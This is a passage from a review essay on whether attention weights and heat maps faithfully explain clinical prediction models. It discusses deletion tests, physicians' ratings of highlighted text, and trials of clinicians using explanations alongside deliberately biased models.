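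The model's design and training matter at least as much as the choice between methods. Pretraining lowered attention's score from 0.053 to 0.019 in otherwise identical transformers. In STraTS, each layer averages a position's old and new representations, which the researchers suspected makes all the representations too similar. Replacing the averaging with the standard addition and normalization raised attention's score from 0.010 to 0.046 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, but lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.064 to 0.048. This fits Mohankumar and colleagues' earlier finding that attention weights have little effect when hidden states are alike.

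The same change made the attention weights less plausible. The researchers used AUC to measure how well each ranking picked out readings that count as severe on a standard organ failure scale. For attention, the AUC fell from 0.611 to 0.542 as the deletion score rose. A developer who chose between the two versions by their agreement with medical knowledge would have picked the one whose weights were a worse guide to what drove its predictions.

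Yeo and colleagues don't say which attention weights they used for the ranking. The models use self-attention, and the paper also mentions an attention layer that pools the events into one summary of the patient. The ranking could come from that layer or from some combination of layers and heads.

Their own method scored highest in three of these four models when they used nearby readings. However, they had trained it to select patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped. This closely resembles the test, so the training may explain part of the method's lead.

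### Records that resemble no patient

Intensive care staff check blood pressure constantly, so a record without any blood pressure readings would be unlike almost anything in a model's training data. If deleting those readings changes the prediction, a deletion test can't show whether the model lost important evidence or responded unpredictably to a strange record.

Results for another method, Dynamask, suggest that this is a real problem. Dynamask searches each record for the entries whose removal most changes the prediction. In STraTS, it scored 0.252 when entries were deleted outright, more than any other method, but only 0.034 when they were replaced with nearby readings. It may have mainly found entries whose absence disrupts the network, rather than the evidence behind its predictions.

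Deleting the same number of randomly chosen events changed the predictions by less than 0.01 on average, so gaps alone don't seem to affect these models much. But random deletion usually leaves some readings of every common variable, whereas deleting by importance ranking may remove all the readings of one. A fairer control would delete every reading of another variable that staff measure equally often.

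Replacing values avoids the gaps but creates other problems. A median blood pressure looks normal by itself but makes little sense next to a high dose of a drug given to raise dangerously low pressure. Yeo and colleagues prefer nearby readings because these best approximate a realistic patient. Yet if a patient's heart rate was 118 at seven o'clock and 121 at eight, swapping one for the other removes almost no evidence. A small change in the prediction could then mean either that the heart rate didn't matter or that the replacement kept the information that did.

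Serrano and Smith remove hidden states and rescale the remaining weights, which keeps the summary vector near its usual size but tests only the attention layer. Researchers could also train a model on records with many artificial gaps so that gaps are no longer unusual inputs. However, they would then be explaining a different model, whose attention weights might well have changed during retraining.

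This problem affects sufficiency tests even more because they remove most of the record. In the pretrained transformer's MIMIC-III mortality task, Yeo and colleagues kept a tenth of the events and filled in the rest from nearby readings. The prediction moved by 0.250 when they chose the events by attention, 0.065 when they used integrated gradients, and 0.051 when they chose at random. Random events probably did best because they are spread over the whole stay and so resemble the full record. A good sufficiency score can therefore reflect how well the remaining events represent the record rather than how much they mattered to the prediction.

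Duplicate evidence can make a deletion test understate an entry's importance, since the network may rely on HbA1c when glucose is deleted. Deleting larger groups of entries reduces this problem but makes the record less realistic.

Fan and colleagues don't report what they replaced the removed entries with. In the comparison by Yeo and colleagues, the choice of replacement alone reversed the ranking of attention and integrated gradients in three of the four models, so it could also have determined which method did better in some of the six comparisons between gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients.

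## What clinicians gain from seeing the weights

A deletion test can show what a model depends on without involving clinicians, but hospitals would display attention weights for clinicians to use. Papers on clinical models often conflate the claims that the weights match medical knowledge, that clinicians like them, and that clinicians make better decisions with them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Clinicians may like seeing weights that never change their decisions, and they may accept a wrong prediction because the weights highlight well-known risk factors.

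### Agreement with known risk factors

Most of the clinical papers compared their maps with medical knowledge by eye. *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models* (2021) instead calculated how well its maps agreed with a simpler model. Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the MIMIC-III records of 10,616 intensive-care patients with cardiovascular disease. The network received 48 variables for each of the first ten hours and predicted whether the patient would die within seven days. An attention layer before the recurrent layer gave each variable a weight for every hour and multiplied the variable by it.

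They also fitted a logistic regression, whose coefficients can be inspected directly. For each variable, they compared the typical attention weight across patients with the size of its largest coefficient. The correlation over the 48 variables was 0.611 (95 percent confidence interval 0.395 to 0.763). The coefficients therefore account for about 37 percent of the variation in attention, the square of the correlation, with an interval of 16 to 58 percent. The correlation comes from one of the ten networks they trained, so retraining could change it.

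The correlation suggests that the network tends to put weight on variables that are also predictive in a simple model. It can't show that the weights are faithful, because the regression is a different model. If the network calculates risk much as the regression does, a hospital could use the regression instead, since its AUC was almost as high (0.779 versus 0.790). If the network does something different, faithful weights ought to differ from the coefficients. Gandin and colleagues say that complete agreement would make no sense for a complex nonlinear model.

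They also point out that the ten variables with the most attention match clinical experience. The list includes two drugs that raise blood pressure, two markers of kidney function, age, male sex and oxygen saturation. But hospitals record most of these variables because they matter in sick patients, so most lists would look plausible. If cardiologists would accept 40 of the 48 variables as risk factors, ten drawn at random would include about eight accepted risk factors.

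Gandin and colleagues describe two patients with heart failure for whom oxygen saturation had the highest weight, though one survived and the other died. They explain that the first patient's saturation was very low only in the first hour, while the second patient's never recovered. This explanation is sensible, but it comes from the oxygen readings rather than the weights. A doctor could not tell from the weights alone which patient was in danger, and the researchers acknowledge that the weights don't distinguish variables that raise the risk from those that lower it.

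### Familiar maps and wrong predictions

A hospital might accept a prediction when its attention map highlights what a doctor would expect, and question it otherwise. This works only if wrong predictions tend to have unexpected maps.

Suppose a model has learned that patients are more likely to die if someone orders a lactate test at night. Its attention map highlights lactate, a familiar warning sign, so the doctor assumes the model responded to the result. If the hospital then starts testing every patient's lactate at night, the model will raise false alarms about people with normal results. The attention maps for these patients will look as reasonable as before, so a doctor who screens predictions for familiar findings will miss these errors.

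Developers can make the same mistake when they choose between networks by how familiar the maps look. They would have made it with the redesigned transformer in Yeo and colleagues' deletion tests.

Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, tested whether a model's predictions are more likely to be right when doctors agree with the maps used to explain them. They trained a transformer to predict from MRI scans and 18 clinical variables whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The maps for each patient combined attention with gradients rather than showing attention alone. Expert physicians scored how well these maps agreed with the information they would use themselves.

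To identify doubtful predictions, the researchers ran the model repeatedly on slightly shifted or mirrored versions of each scan and measured how much the predicted probability varied. A second model used this variation to estimate the chance that a prediction was correct. Adding the physicians' agreement scores had no significant effect on the estimates. With only 60 patients to train the second model and 100 to test it, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that doctors can identify reliable predictions by looking for maps that make sense.

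### Physicians' ratings of highlighted text

In most studies, one or two physicians rated the highlighted text. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes a convolutional network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. The network computes separate attention weights for each of the 8,922 codes, so a summary has one set of highlights for diabetes and another for pneumonia. Each hidden state covers only a short run of neighboring words, which makes the highlights easier to connect with the text than in a recurrent network. Wood-Doughty and colleagues later used linear models to imitate a variant of this network.

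One physician judged the explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, he read passages chosen by four methods, without knowing which method had chosen each one. Each passage consisted of the four words that the method ranked highest, with five words on either side. He marked every passage that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative.

| How the passage was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
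|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did about as well as a search for words resembling the code's description, which used nothing from the network. (The researchers left out the cases in which the search found no matching words, about 12 percent, and note that this favored the search.) A passage can therefore satisfy a physician without showing how the model made its prediction. The physician was judging whether the passage supported the code, and a passage that does is useful to someone who has to check the hospital's coding.

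The comparison with the other two methods is also hard to interpret, because each method explained its own model. For the systolic heart failure code, the physician did not mark the attention passage, which described a leaking heart valve, as informative. He marked the regression's passage, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative. But the attention network may really have relied on the valve, so his ratings don't show that the attention weights misrepresented it.

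Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, tested whether a physician could predict a patient's death from the sentences their model weighted heavily. The model predicts sepsis or death in intensive care from the notes in MIMIC-III, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.78. It gives each sentence an attention weight after a transformer has mixed information between sentences. They selected at most 20 heavily weighted sentences per patient and showed them to an expert physician one at a time. After each sentence, the physician could either predict whether the patient had died or ask for another sentence.

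The physician reached a decision in 98.5 percent of 255 cases, usually after reading about four sentences. The decisions were right for 96.3 percent of the survivors and 69.2 percent of the patients who died. Predicting survival every time would have been right in 53 percent of the cases, so the sentences contained useful information. In a separate task, the physician rated 72.2 percent of the sentences as helpful for understanding the mortality predictions. For sepsis, the ratings applied to whole cases, and 86 percent of the cases had a helpful explanation.

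But Feng and colleagues used only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so their results can't show whether the sentences would have exposed a mistake or made it more convincing. They also didn't compare the sentences with ones chosen at random or by a simpler method, and Mullenbach and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler method might have done well. Feng and colleagues accept that attention may not fully represent the model's behavior and defend it as a source of plausible rationales, a modest claim that fits their evidence.

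Ophthalmologists had similarly judged what Poplin and colleagues' retinal maps highlighted, but they made no diagnoses from them. Larger surveys of explanation methods also depend heavily on opinion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The table gives the results for studies that measured each outcome directly.

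| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation understandable | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians' trust or confidence increased | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnoses or decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians relied less on wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Greater trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. The review also describes a test of 27 ophthalmologists, who often overestimated how well they understood explanations.

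### An experiment on trust

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured trust by asking people to predict when a model would be right. They recruited 180 people from a university psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, and randomly divided them into nine groups. All of them studied a network that identifies birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation.

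The participants then judged which photographs the network would classify correctly. The researchers counted separately how often people correctly predicted the network's successes and its failures. This is a better measure than asking people how much they trust a model, because someone who trusts every prediction would score perfectly on the successes and zero on the failures.

Five groups saw heat maps, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. Groups did significantly better when they saw which concepts mattered, such as stripes, or what change to the picture would alter the prediction. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants gave the heat maps average ratings between 1.5 and 2.1, and the three other kinds of explanation between 6.1 and 7.4.

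The experiment tested heat maps from Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad and two related methods, which Akula and Zhu call "attention" in the title, rather than attention weights. The network has no attention layer, and the participants weren't clinicians. The study is evidence that showing people where a network responded may not help them predict its mistakes, and attention maps also show only location. It doesn't establish how well people would predict mistakes using attention maps, especially of text, where a highlighted word usually has a clearer meaning than a highlighted patch of feathers.

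### Heat maps beside wrong predictions

A trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, examined the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw some predictions from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw Grad-CAM heat maps.

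Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians' accuracy was 2.3 points higher when they saw the heat maps (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2; the table's figures are rounded). The trial therefore can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

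The heat maps did contain signs of the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a doctor who sees a bright area over a bone can't tell from it that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. A map may therefore be faithful enough to reveal a fault to developers and still fail to warn a doctor.

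Other controlled studies have found little benefit from heat maps beyond that of the prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance*, had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumors. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when the surgeons saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps became worse. The review still counts this among its 23 studies with improved decisions, so its total partly reflects the value of AI predictions rather than explanations.

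More detail can make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak's *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians. It reports that the clinicians were most accurate with the simplest version of the AI, and did worse as the researchers added maps of the tumor's location and further confidence figures. The extra detail didn't increase their trust.

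Better heat maps might not reduce clinicians' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) designed the heat-map explanations by hand, so their quality did not depend on an explanation algorithm. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, the heat maps did not reduce this reliance.

Explanations that make doctors compare alternatives look more promising. The review describes two studies by Cabitza and colleagues in which accuracy improved. One gave doctors similar past cases, and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis. The studies had only 16 and 10 participants, so the results need to be replicated.

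Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods, only 2 of which were attention maps. One of those two was in Kobayashi and colleagues' rectal cancer study. None of the controlled experiments on wrong predictions described here used attention weights, so they don't directly show whether attention maps help doctors catch errors.

A suitable experiment would give every doctor the same predictions, some right and some wrong, and vary only the attention map. It could also include false maps as a control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, pairing the AI's recommended dose with shuffled explanations without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but the method would suit attention weights. If doctors decided equally well with a patient's real weights and with shuffled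 ones, any benefit would not come from the information in the weights.

### Explanation or validation

The first argument for requiring explanations is that a doctor who acts on a prediction has to answer for the result. Tonekaboni and colleagues' interviewees wanted reasons they could compare with their own judgment. Without reasons, a doctor can't easily argue that a prediction is wrong for a particular patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives the example of a system that automatically adjusts an anesthetic based on the patient's brain waves. An anesthesiologist who can't tell that the system is responding to a faulty sensor has no basis for stepping in.

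Regulators have partly accepted this argument. According to the University of Michigan article, the US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. European law, according to the anesthesiology review, classes AI for medical decisions as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight. Neither regulator prescribes a particular kind of explanation, so developers could use attention maps to appear transparent with little effort.

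Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current methods are unlikely to give doctors or patients dependable reasons for individual decisions. A highlighted region on an X-ray may contain both relevant and irrelevant features, and the doctor has to guess which one the model used. They recommend testing the model thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They do think explanations can help developers find faults.

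Medicine has precedents for this view. Gandin and colleagues, who favor interpretable models, point out that doctors already rely on laboratory results without fully understanding how the equipment produced them, because regulation makes the results dependable. The anesthesiology review discusses the Bispectral Index, a score from 0 to 100 for the depth of anesthesia. Its formula is secret, but clinical trials led anesthesiologists to trust it. Because of the secrecy, they had to learn from experience that ketamine, for example, can raise the score misleadingly.

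A validation study can show that a model is right for 95 percent of patients, but not whether a particular patient is among the other 5 percent. Explanations are supposed to help doctors find out, and would be valuable if they did. The rectal cancer study and Jabbour and colleagues' trial both tested for this kind of help, and neither found a clear sign of it. For now, the evidence favors Ghassemi and colleagues' position on what a hospital should require before it uses a model.

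A patient contesting a decision needs an explanation of their own case, because a model with good average accuracy can still be wrong about them. That explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually relied on. If an attention map highlights the patient's kidney results when the model relied on an outdated diagnosis, a justified complaint could be rejected. Correcting the disputed entry and running the model again would be safer, because it shows directly whether the prediction depended on that entry.

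Clinical authors have begun to treat attention more cautiously, but not consistently. The anesthesiology review, for example, reaches a mixed verdict on it. The review reports that no prospective trial in anesthesiology has compared AI that explains its predictions with the same AI without explanations. It proposes randomized trials that compare both versions and standard care on patient outcomes, such as low blood pressure during surgery and length of stay.
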